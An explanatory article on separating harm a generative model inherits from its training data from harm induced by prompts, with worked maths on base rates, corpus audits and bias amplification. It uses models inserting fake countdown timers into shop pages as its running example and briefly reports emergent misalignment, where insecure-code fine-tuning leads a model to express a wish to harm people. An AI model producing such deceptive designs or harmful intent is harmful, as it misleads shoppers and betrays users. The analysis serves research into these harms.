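# Separating Harm Inherited from Training Data from Harm Induced by Prompts in Generative Models

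## How training and prompts shape what a model produces

A generative model is a program that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. Developers train it on a very large collection of material, much of it from the internet, and the model can reproduce harmful patterns in that material. It can also produce something harmful because a user asked for it outright or only hinted at it. Researchers try to separate these two causes because they need different fixes.

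A small example shows why inherited harm and prompted harm are hard to separate. The owner of an online lamp shop asks a model for a product page that will help sell more lamps. The model produces a page with a timer beside the price, counting down ten minutes to the end of a special offer. The offer is fake. The timer restarts each time someone loads the page, and the price doesn't change when it reaches zero. The Dutch consumer authority ACM told dozens of shops to stop using misleading timers, which hurry people into buying. In *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists timers that restart on a page refresh among the practices that concern it. Such timers are an example of what researchers call deceptive design, or dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer or trick users against their own interests.

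The owner asked for sales and never asked for a false deadline, but a false deadline is one way to get sales. Or the model may have added the clock only because real shops often use them on pages like this. The code would look the same under either explanation, so the finished page isn't enough to tell which is right. That requires some knowledge of how a model produces its output.

### Pretraining: matching a corpus

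Before training starts, developers collect raw material and clean it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filters that reduce harmful content, delete duplicates and improve the representation of different topics and sources. The remaining text, code or images make up the corpus, on which the model first trains. Because developers select and clean this material, a practice that is common on web pages may be more or less common in the corpus.

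Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For a language model the task is prediction. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In the form that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives, with the letters slightly changed, training tries to maximise

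$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim D}\left[\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the corpus, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it.

This objective rewards a model for matching frequencies. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the corpus pages with a certain opening later include a countdown timer, and the model gives the timer probability $p$. Its average score on that choice is $q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, which holds only when $p = q$. If 20 pages in 100 have the timer, the best prediction is 0.2. A model that favoured the honest pages by giving the timer a lower probability would score worse, because the formula has no term for honesty.

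Real models only approximate this. Most prompts don't exactly match any opening in the corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar openings, and the formula doesn't specify how. Image generators work on a similar principle. A common method trains the model to recover a picture from random noise with the help of its caption, and the caption has the same role as the opening text in a language model.

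This stage produces a base model. Given the first half of a shop page, the model writes a plausible second half. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions.

### Post-training: from predictor to assistant

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. (Some add a "mid-training" stage between the two, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts as part of pretraining.) Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers. The objective is the same sum of log probabilities as before, but only over the answer's tokens. In preference tuning, a judge compares or scores the model's responses, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. The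 judge may be a person or a smaller model that predicts people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

These methods differ in whether they can add new behaviour to a model. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. A reward that happened to favour false countdowns could take them from one page in fifty to one in two, but only if the model already produced them. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because its examples come from outside the model. A few hundred sample shop pages with false countdowns could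 teach a model to produce them.

### Prompts and sampling

The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to write, and it usually comes from more than one party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, sorts messages by role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Tool messages contain the results of actions such as web searches. In general usage, "system prompt" means the standing instructions from the model's maker or the application's builder, and "user prompt" means the user's own words.

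Users may not know that a system prompt exists, and OpenAI warns that users' goals may not align with the developer's. If the lamp shop owner used a website builder, that company may have written "maximise conversions" into a system prompt the owner never saw. The system prompt could then have contributed to the harm even if the user prompt was innocent.

From the prompt, a language model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a complete output. The probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ is then

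$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

that is, the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. At the limit, greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and the randomness disappears.

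Because models sample their outputs, a harm should be measured as a rate. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a model as a function of an input and a source of randomness. They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input alone, such as the probability that a picture will contain a dog. For false countdowns, let $H$ be the set of all pages that contain one. The probability of the harm under prompt $x$ is then the sum of $p(y \mid x)$ over every $y$ in $H$. A single page with a false countdown is weak evidence about this probability, which might be 5% or 95%, so estimating it requires running the same prompt many times.

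The notation $p(y \mid x)$ shows the prompt $x$ but not the training data, which affect the output through the model's parameters. To show both, let $h(D, T, x)$ be the probability of the harm for a model with corpus $D$, post-training $T$ and prompt $x$. Every output depends on all three. A prompt can even make a base model act as a helpful assistant without any change to its parameters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that gave a base model fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved well, then let it write the Assistant's next reply. The sample conversations changed which continuations were probable, and they could do so only because the model had already learned from its corpus how conversations go.

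Neither the data nor the prompt could have produced the clock alone, so it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if one of them had been different than to ask which one produced it.

### Two counterfactuals

Inherited harm is harm that appears in default output and would fall if the training documents showing it were absent. Default output is what the model produces when the prompt names a task but neither asks for the harm nor gives a goal that favours it. Call such a neutral prompt $x_0$, and let $D^-$ be the corpus without the documents that show the harm. The harm is inherited to the extent that

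$$h(D, T, x_0) > h(D^-, T, x_0)$$

The data change and the prompt stays fixed.

Instruction-induced harm is harm that appears, or rises, because of identifiable content in the prompt. Let $x_1$ be the neutral prompt with that content added. The harm is instruction-induced to the extent that

$$h(D, T, x_1) > h(D, T, x_0)$$

Here the prompt changes and the model stays fixed. Adding a sales target to the prompt may be enough to make the model deceive, even without an order to do so.

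In a hypothetical example, a model given a plain request for a lamp page includes a false countdown in 20 pages out of 100. A twin model, trained without the pages that had false countdowns, does so in 4. The difference of 16 points is inherited harm. Adding "help sell more lamps" to the original model's prompt raises the number to 50, and the extra 30 points are instruction-induced harm, so one model can have both problems. The twin's 4 pages are neither inherited nor instruction-induced; perhaps that model derived false countdowns from honest timers. These rates don't establish what caused the false countdown on any one of the 50 pages, including the one the shop owner received.

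Both definitions are imprecise. "A page for a lamp shop" is close to neutral, but "a flash-sale page" names a task that implies urgency. It is also hard to decide which documents show the harm. A regulator's warning about false timers describes them without using them, and a programming tutorial may contain the same code with no customer to mislead. ACM objects only to timers whose deals continue after the deadline, and a saved copy of a web page may not show whether the deal continued.

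Resemblance between corpus and output is not a reliable test of inheritance either. Holtzman and colleagues use the term shared behaviour for a pattern that occurs in both, and call it the simplest kind to search for. They also describe idiosyncratic behaviour, which does not appear to come directly from the training data, and contingent behaviour, where one pattern in the corpus gives rise to a different one in the model. Some patterns in the corpus never reach the output. False countdowns that appear both on the web and in generated pages would count as shared behaviour, which makes inheritance a reasonable guess, but only the comparison with $D^-$ would confirm it.

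That comparison is very expensive because changing the corpus means pretraining again, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders often do not even know what the corpus contains. For the largest models, evidence about inheritance is therefore mostly indirect. Direct evidence about prompts is easy to get, because changing a prompt takes seconds and anyone with access to the model can do it. For example, *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared shop components generated with and without business goals in the system prompt.

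### Post-training as a third cause

Both comparisons hold $T$ fixed, so they leave out post-training as a possible cause. Suppose the judges in preference tuning liked pages with clocks because they looked busy and professional. On the same neutral prompt, the base model might rarely add a false countdown, and the finished assistant might do so often. Since nobody asked for the clock, an analysis that considers only data and prompt would attribute it to the corpus. Comparing $h(D, T, x_0)$ with $h(D, T', x_0)$, where $T'$ is a different course of post-training or none, identifies the real source.

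Post-training can also spread a harm well beyond the examples developers used. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, a known case in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests leads it to express a desire to harm people. This wider effect goes away if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, so the wording of prompts matters during training as well as after it.

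Marks and colleagues' own explanation makes the boundary between the stages less sharp. They propose that a base model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its corpus, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a harm that appears only after post-training may still depend on characters learned from the corpus, and changing either stage would reduce it. The definitions allow for this because they don't require a harm to have only one cause. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

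### Who needs the answer

The source of a harm determines what the model's developer should fix. If the model learned a harmful habit from the corpus, the developer can filter the data or reduce the habit through later training. If a badly chosen reward caused the harm, the developer needs to correct the reward, since a new corpus might not help. The business that deploys the model usually controls only the prompt, but it is still legally responsible. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells firms that they answer for an AI agent as they would for an employee, even when another company supplies it, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. It advises firms to act quickly when an agent breaks the rules, for example by refining prompts. If the firm's own sales target caused the harm, deleting the target should help. If the harm appears by default,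 the firm has to add safeguards or press its supplier for a fix. The user has even less control, because rewording a request does not remove a sales target from a system prompt the user cannot see. The shopper who eventually sees the clock has no prompt to reword.

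## How common a harm is on the web and in training data

A direct test of inherited harm requires training a second model, which few people can afford, so researchers usually start by counting how often the harm occurs in the kind of material that models learn from. This gives a base rate, the frequency of a behaviour in a stated population. The population matters as much as the number, because "ten per cent of pages have a false countdown" could describe shop pages or all pages, the live web or one company's training data, and those rates can differ by a factor of twenty or more.

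### Four rates that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical web of 10,000 pages, shops own 2,000, and 200 of those have a false countdown. The prevalence of false countdowns on the live web is then 2%.

A developer crawls all of it and filters the result. Quality filters tend to discard shop pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, found that shopping sites made up a larger share of Common Crawl, an unfiltered public archive of web pages, than of C4 and FineWeb, two corpora that developers made by filtering such crawls. Suppose the filters here remove 1,500 shop pages, including 150 with false countdowns, and 1,000 other pages. The corpus then has 7,500 documents, and 50 of them show the harm, a prevalence of 0.67%.

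Models train on some documents more often than others, because developers repeat sources they value and because some duplicates remain in the data. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile, an open corpus whose makers deliberately oversampled some sources, are duplicates, as are about half of those in RedPajama, another open corpus. If the imaginary developer trains three times on 2,500 of the non-shop documents and once on everything else, the model sees 12,500 documents, counting repeats, and the prevalence weighted by training frequency is 0.4%.

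The conditional base rate is how often a harm appears among corpus items that resemble the context set by the prompt. Of the 500 shop pages that passed the filters, 50 have a false countdown, so the conditional base rate is 10%.

In symbols, let $h_i$ be 1 if document $i$ shows the harm and 0 if it doesn't, let $n_i$ be the number of times the model trains on it, and let $C$ be the set of documents that resemble the context. The training-weighted rate and its conditional version are

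$$r = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} n_i h_i}{\sum_{i \in C} n_i}$$

For the lamp shop, $r_C$ is the relevant figure, because the thousands of recipes and news stories elsewhere in the corpus barely affect what a model learns to predict after the opening of a shop page.

Someone has to choose $C$, and the rate depends on that choice. It will differ between shop pages, lamp-shop pages and pages announcing a sale. For image generators, the choice is which captions count as matching the prompt. Even the coarsest choice makes a large difference. HTTP Archive, which crawls millions of sites, classed 19.2% of the mobile sites in its 2025 data as online shops, so a harm that occurs only in shops is about five times as common among shops as among all sites.

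Filtering did not change the conditional rate in this example because it removed the same proportion of honest and dishonest shop pages. Real filters may remove them unequally. For example, a filter that removed less visited shops could lower the overall rate of false countdowns but raise the conditional rate, if popular shops used false countdowns more often.

### A crawl of 11,000 shops

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that popular shops use more dark patterns. The study is still the model for measuring deceptive design on the live web, and much later work reuses its categories or data.

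They started from a list of 361,102 popular websites compiled by Alexa, a web traffic company. To find the shops, they tested two automatic classification services on 500 sites they had labelled by hand. Alexa's service missed 93% of the shops and the other missed 18%, so they used the second, which identified 46,569 shops. They then used language detection to select the 19,455 in English.

A crawler then searched each shop for product pages. A small classifier predicted from a web address whether it led to a product, and the crawler accepted a page if it had an "Add to cart" button or something similar. It took at most five product pages per shop, which produced 53,180 pages from 11,286 shops. A second crawler imitated a customer by choosing a size or colour, adding the product to the cart and trying to reach the checkout, saving the page source and screenshots on the way. In a test on 100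 product pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.

The crawler also cut every page into short segments of visible text, including text that changed after the page loaded, such as a countdown. The 13 million segments were too many to read, so Mathur and colleagues merged duplicates and replaced every number with a placeholder, which made "only 3 left" and "only 5 left" the same text. This left about 1.3 million segments, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 10,277 groups of similar wording. One researcher scanned the groups and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers coded 200 of those. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.74. They resolved their disagreements, and one of them coded the rest.

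The team found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of the shops studied. Low-stock messages were the most common type, with 632 instances, followed by countdown timers with 393. Dark patterns were more common on more popular shops, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between popularity rank and dark patterns (rank 1 is the most visited site).

The 393 include honest countdowns to real deadlines, which count as dark patterns because they still hurry the customer. To find the false ones, Mathur and colleagues revisited the shops every four hours for five days and watched what happened when the timers ran out. On 140 shops, 157 timers either restarted with the same offer or expired while the offer stayed open. False countdowns therefore appeared on 140 of 11,286 shops, or 1.2%. Using the headline 11.1% as the base rate for the lamp shop's clock would overstate it ninefold.

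Mathur and colleagues call their overall figure a lower bound. Their method analyses text, so it mostly misses tricks that rely on colour, size or position, such as a greyed-out "decline" button. The crawlers visited only product, cart and checkout pages, so they skipped home pages, search results, account creation and anything that happens after a purchase. They also often failed to complete the checkout, where hidden fees appear, and the study found hidden costs on only five shops.

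### Why later surveys report higher rates

Human inspectors have found far more dark patterns than the crawl did. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) describes a coordinated check by consumer authorities in which 148 of 399 online shops (37%) used at least one of three kinds of dark pattern. Ecommerce News' *40% online shops mislead customers* reports that 42 of the shops (10.5%) used false deadlines, compared with 1.2% in the crawl. A later check covered 314 traders and focused on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, when countdowns are likely to be more common. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 18% of these traders used pressure selling, such as countdowns or claims of scarcity, and that more than half of those cases were misleading. One trader in ten added fees late in the purchase, a practice the crawler almost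 never detected.

Wider definitions give even higher figures. In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works on screenshots. It flagged 375 of 765 popular websites (49.0%) and 246 of 958 popular apps (25.7%). Their 21 categories go well beyond shopping tricks. For example, a website counts if one button stands out more than an equally valid alternative, which is common in cookie notices. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) cites a manual survey that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. A study quoted on the website Deceptive Patterns found them in 97% of the European Union's most popular websites and apps.

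These rates, from 11% to 97%, can't show whether dark patterns have become more common since 2018, when Mathur and colleagues compiled their list of shops. The surveys differ in their definition of a dark pattern, how thoroughly sites were checked and how popular those sites were, and each of these differences can affect the rate more than several years of real change might.

### The unit of counting

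Another source of disagreement is the unit. The same crawl by Mathur and colleagues gives very different rates depending on what goes in the denominator:

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shops with at least one dark pattern | 1,254 of 11,286 | 11.1% |
| Shops with at least one deceptive instance | 183 of 11,286 | 1.6% |
| Instances per product page | 1,818 over 53,180 | 3.4 per 100 |
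| Instances per text segment | 1,818 over about 13 million | 1.4 per 10,000 |

The page figure isn't the share of pages affected, because one page can contain several instances and a single banner can appear on every page of an online shop.

A site-level rate also depends on how many pages someone checks. If each page independently had a probability $p$ of showing the harm, the chance of finding it at least once in $k$ pages would be

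$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 3%, checking five pages per site would give a rate of 14%, and checking fifty would give 78%, even though the sites are the same. Pages on one site share a template, so the real rate rises more slowly with the number of pages checked.

Other studies use different units. Chen and colleagues count generated shop components, such as a single product panel, which are smaller than a page. Salvador (2026), in *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages*, reports an average of 15.7 different design features per shopping journey over 630 simulated journeys. A journey spans many pages, and the features include reviews and suggestions for similar products, which are usually harmless. Comparing any of these counts with the 11.1% would be meaningless without first converting them to a common unit. A model that writes one page at a time is most naturally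 compared with single pages of the same kind.

### Auditing a corpus

When developers have published a corpus, researchers can examine its documents directly instead of the live web. Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching and applied them to ten open corpora. Counting means going through every document and tallying something, such as its length or whether it contains a phone number. Searching uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, so a query for "only 1 left in stock" can return its matches without rereading the corpus.

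Indexing a whole corpus is a fairly recent option. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, 2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that the SwissAI project had filtered for training its language model. They point out that earlier audits relied on samples, one of which covered about 1% of Common Crawl's files. A random sample is good enough for estimating how common a frequent harm is, but poor at finding rare ones. For example, a text that occurs once in ten million documents has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of one million.

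Search also has a weakness: it matches words regardless of what the writer meant by them. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched another corpus for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages that assert it, pages that refute it and news reports of court cases about it, so the number of hits measures how often the subject comes up. A search for false countdowns would likewise return both shops that use them and regulators' warnings about them.

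Mendu and colleagues had a language model label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb as safe, "topical" (discussing a harmful subject) or "toxic" (promoting or containing the harm). Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Topical pages made up 3.4%, 6.8% and 10.6%. Counting both together would have made FineWeb look nearly twice as harmful as the unfiltered Common Crawl, although most of the difference came from topical pages such as news and health advice.

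The totals also don't show how the mix of harms changes. Toxic sexual content was 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.9% of FineWeb, but toxic content about self-inflicted harm, a category that includes extreme dieting, was 0.9% of Common Crawl and 1.6% of FineWeb. Filters aimed at one harm can increase another harm's share of the remaining text.

How much toxic text an audit finds depends heavily on the detector. Elazar and colleagues searched C4 with a list of offensive terms and with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and Twitter. The list flagged 0.01% of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75%, several hundred times as many. The list found almost nothing because C4's creators had already removed pages containing words on a similar list. Mendu and colleagues reported a third rate for C4, 2.1%.

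How common toxic language appears to be also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Elazar and colleagues call a document toxic if any sentence in it is, so long documents have more chances to qualify. By the word list, 17.0% of documents in peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, contain toxic language, against 9.0% in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages. Per token, however, general offensive terms are less than a third as common in the papers as in the web pages. The papers have the higher document rate because they are long, averaging more than 5,000 tokens each.

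None of these audits counted false countdowns. Counting them would be hard because a corpus usually holds only one snapshot of a page, often as plain text without the script that runs the countdown.

### Correcting for classifier errors

Any count that relies on a classifier includes its mistakes, and for rare harms the mistakes can outnumber the real cases, even if the classifier was highly accurate on a test set. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (Yada, Feng and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,178 distinct dark-pattern texts from the data of Mathur and colleagues with 1,178 ordinary texts from the same shops, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. The best classifier was right 97.5% of the time, but half of its test texts were dark patterns, and almost none of the texts on a real website are.

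Suppose 1% of the pages in a corpus are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful pages (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of the clean ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 pages, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 clean pages, which is 297. An audit based on these 387 flags would estimate the rate of harm at 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the flagged pages would be clean.

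If the error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Write $\pi$ for the true prevalence, $r$ for the share flagged, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. The flagged pages are the harmful ones detected plus the clean ones flagged by mistake:

$$r = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0387 + 0.97 - 1}{0.90 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.0087}{0.87} = 0.01$$

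which is the original 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. With the same 3.87% flagged, a specificity of 98% would imply a true prevalence of 2.1%, and a specificity of 96% would imply a prevalence below zero, which is impossible. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or push it below zero. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of hand-checking, because even 500 clean pages leave a standard error of about 0.8 points.

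The correction matters less for common harms. The first stage of Shi and colleagues' detector correctly classified 88% of deceptive test images and 87% of clean ones. If those rates held on the live web, the 47.3% of website screenshots that it flagged would correspond to a true rate of about 45.5%. The rate for app screenshots would fall much further, from 23.6% to about 14%. This is only a rough illustration, since the detector may make different mistakes on apps than on websites.

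Error rates from one set of pages may not apply to another. Mendu and colleagues checked their labeller on 491 pages that experts had labelled. It found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Given the mix of pages in that set, it may have wrongly flagged as many as 6% of the clean ones. If it did the same on ordinary web pages, false alarms alone would exceed the 4.1% of Common Crawl pages it flagged. It probably does better on ordinary pages, because the test set deliberately includes difficult ones, such as news reports that quote hateful statements. If so, its specificity on the test set can't be used to correct the 4.1%.

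A simpler remedy is to check a random sample of what the detector flagged, as Elazar and colleagues did for personal data. Their search pattern for phone numbers matched 505 million strings in The Stack, a corpus of computer code, but only 9% of the matches they inspected were plausible phone numbers, so they reported 45 million. This corrects the count for false alarms without needing the detector's specificity. It doesn't add back the cases the detector missed, which Elazar and colleagues say are hard to estimate.

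### When the corpus is secret

All of these methods need access to the documents, which the developers of the most widely used models rarely give. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, also reviews what other developers had disclosed. It concludes that "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data" of Anthropic's Claude. Meta gave the size of the Llama 2 corpus and said it had left out certain sites with a lot of personal information, but didn't name them. Elazar and colleagues also criticize the lack of disclosure about the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

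Researchers who study such models therefore use the web as a stand-in for the corpus. They take a live-web rate, such as the 11.1% of shops, and in effect assume that filtering, repetition and time have not changed it much. This assumption is safer for a conditional rate than for an overall one, because losing most shop pages need not change the proportion of dishonest ones among those that remain. The rate in the corpus could still be higher if corpora favour popular shops, which use more dark patterns, or lower if they drop the pages most crowded with sales messages.

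An open corpus is a closer stand-in because it has been through filters like those that commercial developers use. But the estimate depends on which corpus is used. C4 and FineWeb both come from Common Crawl, yet the toxic share that Mendu and colleagues measured in FineWeb is nearly twice the share in C4.

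## When a model exceeds its training data

Once researchers know how common something is in a corpus, they can check whether the model produces it at the same rate. Amplification occurs when a model shows a behaviour or imbalance more strongly than the matching part of its training data. For example, if women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of the engineers in generated pictures, the model has apparently amplified an existing imbalance.

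Amplification is puzzling because pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If a group makes up 25% of the data but only 10% of the model's outputs, the model's training score should be worse. Imperfect learning would explain some errors, but it isn't obvious why the errors would consistently overrepresent the majority.

### Occupations in Stable Diffusion

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They chose 62 occupations and used four prompts for each. For engineers, the prompts asked for a photo of the face of an engineer, a portrait photo of an engineer, a photo of an engineer smiling and a photo of an engineer at work. They generated 500 images for each combination of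 occupation and prompt. To represent the training data, they searched LAION for captions that name each occupation and randomly selected 500 of those captions, along with their pictures.

Software then labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman, and the team dropped pictures where it was less than 90% sure. (On a sample of 200 pictures, 98% of the labels matched the majority view of human annotators.) With $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ as the percentage in the training images (no longer post-training, as in earlier formulas), amplification is

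$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Each term is a distance from an even split, so $A$ is positive when the generated pictures are more lopsided than the training pictures. For the engineers above, $A$ is $|10-50| - |25-50| = 40 - 25 = 15$ points.

Across all occupations and prompts the average was 12.57 points. Seshadri and colleagues then noticed that the captions and the prompts were very different kinds of text, and repeated the comparison with closer and closer matches:

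| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | The four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | The four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | The four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar, without gender words | The four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

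These are results for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 gave a similar pattern.

### Why captions distort the comparison

Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the LAION sample, 68% of the captions for female mechanics had a gender word, a pronoun or a recognisable first name, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" has none of these, so the relevant training pictures are those whose captions also have none. Few of those pictures show women.

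The training sample gives an estimate of this effect's size. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in it, so 1,000 pictures would show 176 women and 824 men. Captions had no gender information for 32% of the women (about 56) and 70% of the men (about 577). Women are therefore 56 of the 633 pictures with gender-neutral captions, or 9%. A model that reproduced its data perfectly would draw women 9% of the time when asked for "a mechanic", and this would appear in the first row of the table as almost 9 points of amplification.

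The engineer example works the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) reported that women made up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% in images whose captions didn't. An equal mix of the two gives the overall 25%. Amplification measured against only the captions that don't mention gender is $|10-50| - |10-50| = 0$, rather than 15 points.

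The study's actual results for engineers fit this example less neatly. In the paper's full results, women make up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample. Version 1.5 generated 10.6% women for the "face" prompt, close to the example, but at most 1.6% for the other three prompts. Version 1.4 never exceeded 2.6%. If 10% of the images with neutral captions really show women, mismatched captions explain only part of the engineer result for most of these prompts.

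Captions and prompts also differ in more than gender words. Captions that mention a "president" include the heads of sports clubs and local business associations, while Stable Diffusion mostly generates a head of state for the word, often an American one. To deal with this, Seshadri and colleagues converted captions and prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and kept the 500 nearest captions for each prompt. The captions kept for "president" mostly described world leaders.

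### How much the matching proves

The falling numbers are good evidence that Stable Diffusion follows the conditional base rate for its prompt. Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing its output with the wrong part of the corpus.

The 0.68 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because more than half of the captions mention gender. When prompted with one of these, the model draws the stated gender 98% of the time, and almost any model that follows instructions would show close agreement on them. For captions without gender information, the figure was 2.05 points. Paraphrasing those captions before using them as prompts gave 2.49, which suggests the model wasn't simply reproducing memorised pictures.

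For ordinary prompts the better estimate is 4.35 points, but the amount varies widely by prompt. The "face" prompt left 1.11 points of amplification, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the "portrait photo" prompt left 8.72. The averages also exclude any occupation whose majority gender changed between training and generation, because the formula isn't designed for reversals, so they miss some of the largest discrepancies. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample but between 4.8% and 18.3% of those that version 1.4 generated. Writers shifted the other way on three of the four prompts, from 30.2% women to more than 60%.

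Output that closely matches the training data can still be harmful. People type short, vague prompts and get skewed images, even if the training images with vague captions are equally skewed. The skew also depends heavily on wording. When the same model was prompted for attorneys, 9.4% were women in "a portrait photo" and 65.1% were women "at work". Newer generators also produce skewed images from vague prompts. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 3,217 gender-neutral prompts. About 3% of the people mowing a lawn were women, compared with 88% of those looking after a baby. The study didn't examine training data, so it can't show how much of this skew is amplification.

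The caption problem changes what a developer should fix. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" until women made up half of all engineers would leave the pictures with neutral captions as skewed as before, and those captions are the ones that resemble what users type. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like real prompts.

### Why a correlation can miss amplification

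*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by some of the researchers who tested the newer generators, appears to give a simpler answer. The researchers labelled the perceived gender of people throughout a version of LAION with 400 million pictures. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the captioned pictures with the share in Stable Diffusion's output. A linear fit between the two shares accounted for 63–64% of the variation between categories. They attribute the rest to indirect associations between words, nonlinear effects of the data and amplification.

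The 64% measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it doesn't mean that 64% of the bias was inherited and 36% was amplified. The line can fit perfectly even when amplification is severe. If a model doubled every category's distance from an even split, turning 45% women into 40% and 30% into 10%, the training rates would predict the output exactly. Detecting amplification therefore also requires checking the slope of the line.

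Some of the unexplained variation may come from outside the training images. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP, a separately trained model whose data are not public. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) isolated the effect of text embeddings by training a small generator with biased embeddings on 36,000 images that showed equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the images it generated, 59.6% of the nurses were women and 55.4% of the philosophers were men, an imbalance that an audit of the training images alone would not have predicted.

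### How sampling enlarges an imbalance

Even a model that has learned the right probabilities may not produce outputs at those rates. Pretraining matches frequencies on the assumption that the model will draw from its probabilities as they are, and in practice users and developers often change them. For a language model, the temperature $\tau$ turns each probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

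At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so a 60/40 split between two words becomes about 69/31, because $0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) \approx 0.69$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0, as in greedy decoding. A language model that has learned that 60% of the nurses in some context are women could then write about a female nurse every time.

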